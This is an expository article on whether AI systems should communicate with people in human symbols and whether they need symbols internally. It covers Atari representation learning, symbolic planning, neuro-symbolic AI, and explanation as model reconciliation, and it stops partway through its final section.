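# Symbols as a Shared Language Between People and AI, and Whether AI Needs Symbols Internally

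## Symbols, learned representations and the two questions about them

In artificial intelligence, a symbol is a discrete, reusable sign that stands for something and combines with other signs by rules. Examples include words, chess notation and the terms of a logical formula. For several decades, much of the field built programs that reasoned over symbols their programmers had written down. Most current systems instead form their own numerical encodings of the world during training, which people generally cannot read. One question this raises is whether such a system should still explain itself and take instructions in symbols that its users understand. The other is whether a system needs symbols in its own reasoning to reach general intelligence.

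In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) distinguish the question of whether people and AI need shared symbols from the question of whether AI needs symbols for its internal reasoning. They say researchers often treat the two as one. They argue that people and machines need shared symbols whatever the answer to the second question, which they leave open. The paper appeared in the Blue Sky track of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which is for proposing research directions.

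### One scene described three ways

Montezuma's Revenge is a video game first released in 1984 for Atari machines. In its opening room, the player's character has to fetch a key, and a skull on the lowest platform blocks the way. Suppose the character has climbed down and the skull is immediately to its left.

The first description of this moment is the picture on the screen, a grid of 33,600 pixels (160 wide and 210 high), each with a colour. The grid contains everything a player needs, but it doesn't mark which pixels belong to the skull and which to the wall behind it.

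A second description comes from a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights arranged in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce some measure of error. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, trained networks of this kind on 22 Atari games, including this one. Their own method trained a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive frames from pairs of non-consecutive frames, without any labels for objects such as the skull. The trained network turned each frame into a list of 256 numbers, which for our scene might begin 0.13, −1.72, 0.05. Such a list is a learned representation, a numerical encoding that a system forms in training and whose parts may not match human concepts.

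The third description is a set of facts: *skull-on-left* is true, *on-lowest-platform* is true, and *holding-key* is false. Each sign stands for a concept, meaning a property or relation that a user can name and that is true or false of a situation. The sign *skull-on-left* applies to every frame where the skull is on the left, whatever its exact pixel position. It also combines with other signs. For example, adding "not" gives another usable fact, *skull-not-on-left*, whose truth value follows from that of *skull-on-left*.

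Anand and colleagues measured how much of the game's state could be recovered from the list of numbers. They could do this because an Atari console keeps the state of the game in 128 bytes of memory, and commented copies of the game code show what many of the bytes stand for. For Montezuma's Revenge they labelled 15 variables, including the character's coordinates, the positions of other figures and the room number. They then froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier to predict each variable from the 256 numbers. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. The average F1 for this game was 0.78, compared with 0.08 for always guessing the most common value and 0.87 for a network trained directly on the labels.

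A network with random weights and no training scored 0.68. This means that much of what the classifiers recovered came from the picture and the general layout of the network, and only a modest part from learning. A linear classifier finds only what the network has encoded in a fairly direct form, so a score of 0.78 does not mean that the rest of the information is missing. People had to name the variables and supply thousands of labelled frames before anyone could look for those variables in the network. Training such a classifier is one way to ground a symbol, that is, to link it to the situations it applies to. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book from the Arizona State group, describes the same procedure for this game, in which a classifier takes the image or the memory state and decides whether a concept is present.

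Game-playing systems usually acquire their representations through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In modern versions, a neural network maps what is on the screen to the next action. Montezuma's Revenge was hard for this approach because the player must carry out a long, consistent sequence of actions to reach the first reward, and random trial almost never produces such a sequence. According to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), every such method of the time failed to learn to play the game successfully. The agent in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) averaged 10,000 points. Its weights encode a way of getting past the skull, but they contain no statement about skulls that a player could read.

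### A symbolic planning model

Facts become useful for deciding what to do once there are rules about how actions change them. A symbolic planning model describes a task by facts, and by actions with preconditions, effects and costs. Take the action *move-left* in the scene above:

- Its precondition is *skull-not-on-left*. If that fact is false, the action fails.
- Its effect is to change the character's position. In a simple version it removes the fact *at-position-5* and adds *at-position-4*.
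- Its cost might be 1, for one step.

The precondition comes from *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), which used this game to study explanation. The numbered positions and the cost of 1 are only for illustration. In the paper's model, an action's cost can depend on the facts. For example, the *attack* action, which the paper added to the game, costs at least 500 when *skull-on-left* is true. The agent's whole plan of jumping over the skull and going on to the key costs 20, so attacking is possible but a bad idea.

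The general form is short. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action is applicable if *s* satisfies its preconditions, and the next state is then

*s′* = (*s* − DEL) ∪ ADD,

where DEL is the set of facts the action makes false and ADD the set it makes true. Add a starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner can search for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other, preferring cheap sequences if the model has costs. The planner needs no experience of the game and no training data. It does need the model, and somebody usually has to write it, in a standard notation such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

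A person can read such a model and dispute it. Someone who thinks the character can walk through the skull can point to the one line they disagree with, the precondition of *move-left*. A list of 256 numbers has no comparable line to point to.

### Two motives for wanting symbols

A hand-written planning model serves two purposes at once, since the planner reasons with it and a person can read it. This may be why the purposes are easy to confuse. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish symbols used as a lingua franca between people and AI from symbols used as abstractions that a system produces for its own reasoning. A symbolic interface serves the first purpose by letting a system explain itself and take advice in symbols its users understand, whatever it computes with inside. Internal symbols are those a system uses in its own reasoning.

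In practice, it is easy to confuse the two questions. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025), a paper on linking neural and symbolic models, describes neural systems as inherently less interpretable than symbolic ones. It also attributes their unreliable outputs to a lack of internal symbols that match human ones and a lack of explicit ways to manipulate them. Poor interpretability is a problem for the people who deal with a system, whereas unreliable output is a problem with how the system reasons and would remain even if nobody asked for an explanation.

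Sreedharan and colleagues built an example of shared language without internal symbols. The agent has a model of the game that the user cannot read, possibly a neural network or just a simulator. Their method only requires a way to sample from this model what happens when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A user watches the agent jump over a skull and asks why it did not simply walk left. The system answers that *move-left* would have failed because its precondition, *skull-not-on-left*, was false. This explanation and the small model built afterwards to support it use the user's concepts, but the agent chose its actions without them. The researchers explicitly take no position on how an AI system should reach its decisions.

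Their test on Montezuma's Revenge is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the system worked from the console's memory rather than a trained network's internal state. Programmers had stored the positions of objects in that memory in an orderly way. A user cannot read those bytes either, so the system's reasoning is still separate from its explanation. But facts may be harder to recover from a learned representation.

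*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes the reverse case, a program called Latplan designed to remove the need for a person to write the planning model. Latplan trains on unlabelled pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after one legal move. One network compresses each image into a row of true-or-false values and learns to redraw the image from them. Other networks sort the changes between rows into numbered actions and work out the preconditions and effects of each. Given pictures of the start and the goal, Latplan writes an ordinary planning problem and passes it to a standard planner. In one example, the planner solved a fifteen-tile sliding puzzle in 14 moves, the fewest possible under the learned model.

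These fully meet the definition of symbols above. They are discrete, recur across situations, and combine by rules that an off-the-shelf planner can follow. But their names are only *z0* to *z199*. Action *a1*, for example, requires *z36* to be true and *z16* to be false, among other conditions, and makes *z60* true, but nobody can say what *z36* stands for. One could try to label the 200 propositions afterwards, but nothing in the training makes any single one match a human concept. Latplan can draw its plan as a series of pictures, so a viewer can watch the tiles move, but the condition that made a move possible remains unnamed.

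The remaining combinations are more familiar. A planner that uses a human-written model has both a shared language and internal symbols. The 2018 game-playing agent had no shared language, and its designers gave it no internal symbols. Whether networks like it develop something like symbols on their own is an empirical question and part of the dispute over what general intelligence requires.

### What "neuro-symbolic" refers to

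Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbolic representations or programs. Latplan is one, and so is the explanation system of Sreedharan and colleagues when the agent it explains is a neural network. Calling a system neuro-symbolic therefore doesn't answer either question.

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, wrote that the field had no generally accepted formal definition and proposed one. In their definition, a logical language determines which assignments of values to the symbols satisfy a formula, a belief function (often a neural network) gives each assignment a weight, and inference adds up the weights of the satisfying assignments. Their example uses a camera in a mathematics department and the rule that someone is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. Suppose the network gives "happy" a probability of 0.9, "coffee" 0.5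 and "publication" 0.2, and treats the three as independent. The rule fails only when the person is happy but has neither, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so it holds with probability 0.64. This definition reflects a stricter and older sense of "neurosymbolic", in which the symbolic part is logic.

The term "neurosymbolic" is often used more loosely. The computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six ways of combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) arranges them by how tightly the parts fit together. Conventional neural networks are the loosest kind. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, belongs to the next kind, in which a symbolic search uses a neural network for guidance. Other kinds turn logical rules into penalties during training. The tightest kind fully integrates symbolic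 reasoning into the network, an ideal that Kautz thought no existing system had reached.

Frontier AI systems now routinely combine neural networks with symbolic tools, mainly to improve reasoning. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that large language models already use combinatorial solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both while answering and as a source of training signals. They cite AlphaProof, which generates mathematical proofs with a neural network and checks them formally.

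They also give a warning relevant to the shared-language motive. A driving system might have internal symbols for "red light" and "pedestrian" but be trained only on whether it stops correctly. Since it must stop for both, it can learn to register pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The error appears when someone reuses the symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must not hit a pedestrian. An English label on an internal variable therefore does not prove that the variable means what an English speaker would expect.

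### Explainable and advisable systems

The title of the 2021 paper continues "for Explainable and Advisable AI Systems", and the two adjectives describe communication in opposite directions between people and the system. A system is explainable if it can justify its decisions to the people who use it. Scaraggi and colleagues note that some authors reserve "interpretable" for how easily a person can understand the model's behaviour in the first place. A system is advisable if people can change how it behaves by stating a rule, a preference, a goal or a fact. Advice differs from supplying more training examples because the person states the point directly.

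Advisability was an early ambition of the field. John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which he presented at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In a progress report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described the project as a way of instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives an order, such as "jump now", while a declarative one states a fact, such as "touching the skull is fatal", from which the program must work out that it should jump. The report also mentions a programming language for manipulating symbolic expressions, later called Lisp, that McCarthy intended to use for the Advice Taker.

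McCarthy's program would reason directly with the sentences a person typed in, so a statement needed no translation before it could have an effect. A learned system has no such place to put a sentence. *LIMEADE* (2020), a method for updating opaque models, addresses the problem of turning high-level human advice into a correction to an arbitrary learned model that uses different features from those in the advice. Builders of a particular system can also design it to take advice from the start. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) presents an "advisable" driving model, in which one network encodes a sentence of advice and feeds the result to the vehicle's controller. With advice, the model predicted how to control the car more accurately than the baselines did, but the data consisted of short clips, and each piece of advice applied only within its clip. The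 paper left for later work general rules that would govern all of the car's driving, which are closer to what McCarthy had in mind.

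## The argument that AI systems should communicate in human symbols

A general rule, such as "never touch a skull", takes one sentence to state and may take a great many examples to convey in any other way. Kambhampati and colleagues build their case for a symbolic interface on this difference. They make it in continuous prose, but it can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. People need to question AI systems about their decisions and give them instructions, and this communication should suit the people.
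2. It can take place in the system's own learned representation, in raw signals, or in shared symbols. Raw signals are images, videos or motion paths exchanged without naming anything in them.
3. Using the learned representation would leave people with the work of understanding it.
4. Raw signals put too heavy a mental load on people once a task becomes complex.
5. The symbols must already mean something to the people who use them.
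6. Therefore, AI systems should support an interface in their users' symbols, whatever they compute with inside.

None of the premises depends on how the system reaches its decisions, so the conclusion applies to a neural network as much as to a planner.

### The need to question and instruct

Kambhampati and colleagues mostly take for granted that AI systems need to communicate in human symbols. They blame many of current AI's problems on systems that can neither take explicit advice nor explain themselves, but they rely on an earlier article by Kambhampati to support this claim.

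European law gives this argument some independent support. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too low. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough for them to understand and challenge the decision. The court suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, and held that handing over the algorithm alone would not be sufficiently concise and intelligible.

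The ruling puts this duty on the company, whose staff could write the explanation. So it supports the claim that people need intelligible reasons, but not the claim that the system itself has to produce them. The difference may be small in practice, because if nobody at the company can interpret the model, the staff have little to base an explanation on.

### Whether there are only three channels

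Kambhampati and colleagues list the alternatives in a single sentence and don't argue that the list is complete. They mention another possibility, a direct link between brains and machines that would reduce the need for language, but set it aside as too remote.

Another option is to invent new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words for each other's concepts. A short word is easier to combine with others than a long description, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". These new words would be discrete and reusable, so they count as shared symbols. But they call into question the requirement that symbols *already* mean something to users, because users would first have to learn them.

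People could also test what a system does instead of relying on explanations. Hewitt and colleagues consider such testing useful but not enough to specify goals or predict future behaviour.

The channels can also be mixed. In EXPAND, a system from Kambhampati's group, a person labels the objects that matter for a decision, and an object detector turns the labels into image regions for the learning agent. The person communicates in symbols, but the agent receives a raw signal. The listed channels are therefore better read as components that can be combined, and the argument only has to show that symbols should be among them.

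The case against using the learned representation directly is very brief. Kambhampati and colleagues say that requiring people to understand the representation would be a poor way to design our own future, which is a value judgement. Hewitt and colleagues point out, more concretely, that researchers can already inspect every step of a network's computation, yet nobody considers this sufficient for understanding the network.

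People can still learn some of what a network has learned. Hewitt and colleagues describe a study in which researchers extracted chess concepts unknown to human players from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to four grandmasters. But all four had won world championship titles, and the researchers had to develop one method for finding the concepts and another for teaching them. This is a promising way for experts to learn from a machine, but it would not have helped the customer in Austria.

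### Showing compared with telling

Much of the argument depends on the claim that raw signals overload people. If they didn't, images and demonstrations would be an obvious alternative to symbols. Kambhampati and colleagues call the load "intolerably high" but cite no measurement of it. They suggest that the load may be why humans evolved a symbolic language, and they point out that people invent names even for largely physical skills, such as the "pick and roll" in basketball. Both points give the claim some support, but neither shows how heavy the load is.

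In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of the claim on pairs of people. One person taught the other which objects to collect in a computer game. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, giving eight kinds. Some kinds gained a point and the others lost one, but only the teacher could see these values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed a message or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the value of each kind.

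Words might help because a short phrase can convey a whole rule. Each of the eight kinds can be good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner who has worked out the values of five kinds by watching still has 2³ = 8 rules to choose from. One teacher's message, "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", gives the values of all eight kinds. With ten yes-or-no features there would be 1,024 kinds of object, but a rule about two of the features would still fit in a short sentence.

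In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners who received messages gave more correct values than those who watched demonstrations. The advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a rule simpler than the true one, although the evidence for this was weaker. For example, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and everything else is bad.

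In a second experiment, participants reported how difficult they found the game. With the more complex of its two rules, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the task hard. This supports the claim about mental load when a system explains itself by showing what it does, because the person is then the learner and has to infer the rule. When a person advises a system by demonstration, the person has the easy role, and the main risk is that the machine infers the wrong rule.

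Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise a common way of giving AI systems advice, in which people compare pairs of recorded behaviours and say which they prefer. They accept that this can in theory convey any preference, but call it "wildly cumbersome" when people could simply say what they want.

Words aren't always better than demonstrations, even between people who see the same things. In an earlier game from *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), an object's value depended on its shape and exact colour. When teacher and learner both saw the shapes and colours, learners averaged 100 points with messages and 98 with demonstrations, out of a possible 186. Demonstrations gave learners a broader but less precise idea of the rule, while messages better conveyed that one particular combination of shape and colour was worth the most. So the advantage of telling depends on what people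 need to convey. No experiment of this kind establishes that the load from raw signals is intolerable in general.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Some knowledge can hardly be put into words. People can state explicit knowledge, such as the rules of chess or a hospital's procedure for admitting patients, but they can use tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise a face, without being able to state it fully. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the difference in 1966 by observing that we know more than we can tell.

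Early AI did badly at tacit tasks because nobody could write down the rules for them. Learning from examples avoided this problem. In 2021 Kambhampati argued that researchers had then begun to treat every task as tacit, which he called "Polanyi's revenge". They trained systems on huge numbers of examples even where people had explicit knowledge and were willing to share it. For instance, researchers have trained a network on billions of examples to solve a Rubik's Cube, which has a few simple rules.

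Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people and AI should continue to exchange images, videos and demonstrations, with a symbolic interface in addition. Someone teaching a robot to pour tea, for example, could guide its arm and then say "never over the laptop". This position is compatible with the objection that tacit skill is better shown than told. Sumers and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to physical skills, and that teachers of music, dance, cooking and martial arts rely heavily on demonstration even though these fields have large vocabularies.

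In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) takes the objection much further. Cheng argues that if readable rules could completely describe what a large language model does, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s and ran on IF-THEN rules taken from interviews with specialists. Because expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. If Cheng is right, a symbolic interface can describe only the least valuable part of what a system knows.

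This argument has gaps. The expert systems of the 1980s show only how far people got by interviewing specialists, and a better set of readable rules might get further. Even if part of a model's ability can't be put into rules, the rest may still be valuable.

Cheng also argues from the nature of skill, using the story of Cook Ding, a master butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. Cheng holds that discrete rules cannot, even in principle, express quantities that depend on each other continuously in this way. But differential equations do express such relationships, and they are strings of discrete symbols. Reading equations can't make someone a skilled butcher, which is a good reason to teach butchery by demonstration, but it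 doesn't show that the skill is impossible to describe.

A symbolic interface doesn't have to describe everything a system can do. A user who asks why an agent jumped over a skull wants to know about that decision, and one missing precondition may be a sufficient answer. Cheng accepts that partial and approximate explanations of neural networks are valuable. It is harder to determine how much of a task people can put into words. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their strongest claims to complex tasks that involve both explicit and tacit knowledge, and to domains that people designed. Driving requires both kinds of knowledge, since steering is largely tacit while right-of-way rules are explicit.

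### Why the symbols have to be the users' own

A system might develop discrete symbols for its own use, as Latplan does, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that such symbols would be unsuitable for communicating with people. A machine forms them to make its computation more efficient, so there is no reason to expect them to match the distinctions people make. They compare this with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it. On a common reading, this is because words get their meaning from a way of life, and we do not share the lion's.

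This premise has more reasoning behind it than the others, but that reasoning rests on expectations rather than research findings. The premise is also weaker for systems that learn from human language, because their training favours distinctions that people make. There is a separate dispute about how far fluent language models meet the need for shared symbols. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the prediction that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. They predict instead that the gap will widen once machines outperform people, because such machines will use concepts that people have never needed.

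The lion example also raises a problem for the proposed solution. If understanding depends on a shared way of life, giving the lion an English dictionary would not be enough. Similarly, a driving system that registers pedestrians as red lights could use the terms "pedestrian" and "red light" fluently and still mean something else by them.

The 2020 game by Sumers and colleagues shows that words can fail even between people who share a language. In one version, the teachers saw what each object was worth but not its shape or colour. They could not mention the features that mattered, so they sent messages such as "top left corner is the best". Their learners averaged 59 points, the same as players who had no teacher. Learners who were given demonstrations averaged 105, even though their teachers couldn't see the shapes and colours either. When two parties perceive a situation differently, a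 raw signal such as a demonstration may be safer than words. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then giving specific corrections in words.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate part of this difficulty. They say the grounding of a symbol should follow the user's understanding as closely as possible, for example through a classifier trained on cases the user has marked. They expect errors in the grounding and want systems either to tolerate them or to go back to the user. Sharing a word is useful only if both sides apply it to roughly the same cases, so their premise requires more than the shared vocabulary it first appears to.

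The premise as stated is too strong in another respect. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves expect that people's existing vocabulary will sometimes be inadequate, particularly with systems that outperform them, and propose that the system then teach its users new concepts. Users therefore have to understand the symbols when the system uses them, but they may have learned some of those symbols from the system.

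### Sun's argument from compression

Jun Sun, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, reaches much the same conclusion from a theory about why reasoning exists in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He starts from what he calls the Compression Principle, which is that every computational model is a simplified representation of reality and that explicit symbolic reasoning compensates for the information left out.

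Sun derives the Modeling–Reasoning Trade-off from this: a system needs less explicit symbolic reasoning as its model of the world becomes richer. Early computers had little memory and data, so their programmers had to use crude models and make up for them with reasoning. Modern systems have enough memory and data for rich models, so they need less reasoning to compensate. People's memory and attention, however, have hardly changed. Sun concludes that symbols are moving from inside AI systems to the boundary between those systems and people, who still need symbols to specify, check and regulate what the systems do.

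Sun illustrates this with a traffic light. A human driver can't track every vehicle, pedestrian and patch of ice at a busy junction, so the light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. If all the vehicles were autonomous, exchanged information and predicted each other's paths, each could work out directly whether it was safe to go, and none would need the light. But a pedestrian still couldn't inspect the internal state of hundreds of vehicles, and a city couldn't write laws about neural representations, so he expects the light may remain for their sake.

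Few would dispute that every model simplifies reality. Sun also claims, without giving an argument, that reasoning compensates for what a model leaves out, yet he writes that no amount of reasoning can recover information the model never contained. The two statements are compatible if reasoning draws out what a model implies but does not state. But then a richer model would not necessarily reduce the need for reasoning. For example, the rules of a fifteen-tile puzzle describe the puzzle completely, but a planner still has to search for the solution.

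Sun accepts that rich models will still need planning and inference, and he applies the trade-off only to *explicit symbolic* reasoning. The Compression Principle does not explain why symbolic reasoning in particular should decline. He relies on history for that claim, and his case is reasonable, since learned models have replaced hand-written grammars in translation and hand-designed features in computer vision. But he offers no measurements, and the symbolic tools now attached to language models are hard to reconcile with a simple decline.

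The traffic light is a less suitable example than it looks, because it determines who goes first as well as summarising the traffic. Two vehicles with perfect knowledge of a junction would still need a convention for taking turns, and whether one can go safely depends on what that convention requires the other to do.

When a power failure darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis fell back on another human convention. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before they proceed, and so many did so at once that the backlog added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars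 froze and caused traffic jams. Sun's example is a junction with no human drivers, so the outage doesn't refute him, but it shows how far current traffic is from that example.

Sun's claim about people is better supported. Engineers at North Carolina State University (NC State) have proposed a junction where autonomous vehicles coordinate with one another and with the computer that controls the signals. When enough of them approach, a new white light comes on, which means that human drivers should follow the car in front. In simulations, the scheme shortened travel times and saved fuel, and a later version from NC State takes pedestrians into account. The vehicles coordinate by radio, and the engineers added the white light so that human drivers would know what to do.

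Sun goes further than Kambhampati and colleagues in predicting that AI will need internal symbols less and less. But his case for a symbolic interface rests on the limits of human memory and attention, which would be the same even if that prediction turned out to be false.

### The symbolic persona

Kambhampati and colleagues expect symbolic interfaces to be modest in the near term, handling particular explanations and pieces of advice. In the long term, they imagine giving an AI agent a "symbolic persona", a way of presenting itself to people in symbols regardless of how it works internally. They suggest that humans may have evolved something similar to communicate with each other, but they offer no evidence for this and admit that it may seem far-fetched.

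In a footnote, Kambhampati and colleagues add that such a persona might eventually change how the machine thinks. Philosophers have long argued that language, which humans developed essentially for communication, went on to shape human thought. If the same happened to machines, the distinction between a symbolic interface and internal symbols might disappear. They don't propose a mechanism, but the change might begin if people regularly corrected a system in their own terms and its developers trained it on those corrections. That training would encourage the system to represent the distinctions that people make.

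The two questions would then be independent when a system starts out, but might not stay that way. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that machines might differ from people in this respect, because their capacities are different from ours and may let them use a human language without being confined by it.

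## What an explanation has to do for the person who receives it

An explanation can be true and use familiar words but still leave a person as puzzled as before, so a symbolic interface needs a way to choose what to tell them. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University starts from the idea that a system's behaviour puzzles people when their picture of the system or its surroundings differs from the system's own. An explanation should correct the part of their picture that is causing the confusion.

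### Explanation as model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block elsewhere, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know about the danger.

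The robot plans with one symbolic model, and the person judges the plan by another, which is their understanding of the robot's model. In the person's version, *move* has no precondition about the arm, so the best plan leaves out the tucking. Chakraborti and colleagues call dealing with this difference "model reconciliation". The robot gives the person changes to make to their model until the robot's plan is also the best one in that model. Here, the robot only needs to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm.

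Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define this exactly. Let *M*ᵣ be the robot's model, *M*ₕ the person's model of the robot, and π a plan with the lowest possible cost in *M*ᵣ. An explanation *E* is a set of changes to *M*ₕ, each of which brings it into line with *M*ᵣ, such that

cost of π in (*M*ₕ + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M*ₕ + *E*).

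The changes can be to any part of a planning model, including the preconditions, effects and costs of actions, the starting facts and the goal. Nobody has a planning model written out in their head, so in practice *M*ₕ is the robot's estimate of what the person believes.

The definition draws on research into how people explain things to each other. They tend to compare what happened with an alternative, select a few causes out of many, and take account of what the listener already believes. When a person asks why a system did one thing instead of another, the alternative they have in mind is called the foil. If they name a foil, as in "why didn't you just move?", the robot only has to show that its plan is better than that one. If they ask "why this plan?", the robot has to rule out every alternative, which is the case the equation above covers.

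A robot could also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects, even if another plan would be more efficient. This is called explicable planning. It works only if the expected plan is possible. For example, a person might expect a Fetch robot to drive off with its arm out, but the robot might fall over if it did.

### Finding the smallest explanation that works

Sreedharan and colleagues also use a search robot in a damaged building, whose operator has only the original floor plan. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The robot has to reach a particular room and takes a route that costs 12. The operator expects it to use the main corridor, which would cost 7. The robot's map contains three facts that the operator's map lacks:

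- *b*: rubble blocks the main corridor.
- *d*: the storeroom door is jammed.
- *w*: a wall in the east wing has collapsed.

No route to the room goes through the storeroom or the east wing. The robot can tell the operator any combination of the three facts, so there are 2³ = 8 possibilities.

| Facts told | Cheapest route on the operator's updated map | Is the robot's route now the best? |
|---|---|---|
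| none | 7 | no |
| *b* | 12 | yes |
| *d* | 7 | no |
| *w* | 7 | no |
| *b*, *d* | 12 | yes |
| *b*, *w* | 12 | yes |
| *d*, *w* | 7 | no |
| *b*, *d*, *w* | 12 | yes |

Four of the eight combinations are complete, meaning that no alternative looks better to the operator afterwards. The smallest contains only *b*. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest possible changes.

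A program can find one without checking every combination. It starts from the person's model with no changes, then tries single changes, then pairs, then larger sets. For each set, it runs a planner to find an optimal plan in the changed model, and it stops as soon as the robot's plan is equally good. Because it tries smaller sets first, the first set that works is as small as possible. To save time, it gives priority to changes that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the person. In the example, only *b* affects such an action, so the search succeeds at the second model it checks.

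The number of combinations doubles with each extra difference, so ten differences give 1,024. Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search on Blocksworld, a standard set of planning problems about stacking blocks. On one problem it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. On an easier problem it took 2 and 48 seconds. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that the problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than the better-known class NP. Roughly, this is because the program has to find a suitable set of changes and, for each set it considers, rule out every better plan.

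The search can make explanations much shorter. In Blocksworld and a set of planetary rover problems, the two models differed in ten places, and the minimally complete explanations contained only one to three of those differences. In a set of delivery problems, however, the models differed in five places and the explanations needed four or five. Chakraborti and colleagues produced the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model, so these figures don't show how much shorter explanations would be for real people's mistakes.

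They also tried a faster method, which replaces the check for the best plan with simpler tests, such as whether every action in the robot's plan contributes something. On two of the delivery problems, this method returned three facts when a complete explanation needed five. A person given those three facts could still have thought of a better plan.

### When the person learns more later

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. Suppose someone knows that the Fetch robot must tuck its arm before moving, and then learns that it must also lower its torso. They don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so they expect a separate step to lower it, and the robot's plan looks wrong again.

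An explanation is monotonic if no further fact from the robot's model can undo it in this way. For Fetch, a monotonic explanation needs two facts. One is that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The other can be either that moving requires a lowered torso or that moving requires a tucked arm. In the damaged building, *b* alone is enough, since every combination that includes it works.

The two explanations for Fetch are the same length and equally good by the formal definition, but people may still prefer one of them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that users value formally equivalent explanations differently. Sreedharan and colleagues report that people in an earlier study preferred explanations about the effects of actions.

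### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

The method above makes the strong assumption that the robot knows the person's model. Sreedharan and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the robot keep a list of things the person might or might not believe. If the list has *k* items, the person's model has 2ᵏ possible versions. The robot can look for one explanation that works in all of them, or in as many of the likely ones as possible. It can also ask questions to narrow them down.

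Suppose a route through a courtyard would cost 9, but the robot has found the courtyard flooded. If the robot can't tell whether the operator knows about the flood, it can mention both the rubble and the flood to be safe, or it can ask whether the operator thinks the courtyard is open and leave out the flood if the answer is no. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) develops a version of this approach in which the system assigns probabilities to what the person may believe.

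A rival approach puts less weight on estimating the person's beliefs. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the person's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the operator asks why the robot didn't use the main corridor, the planner searches for a plan that does use it. The operator can then compare that plan with the original, or learn that no such plan exists. This answers the question asked, but the operator may have to ask several questions before finding out about the rubble.

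Model reconciliation also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot. When told that the corridor is blocked, the operator has to work out that the route costing 12 is now best. This is easy on a small map but may be hopeless in a large scheduling problem. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest allowing for people who find only nearly optimal plans, but this still assumes they plan fairly well.

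### Fidelity, completeness, brevity and usefulness

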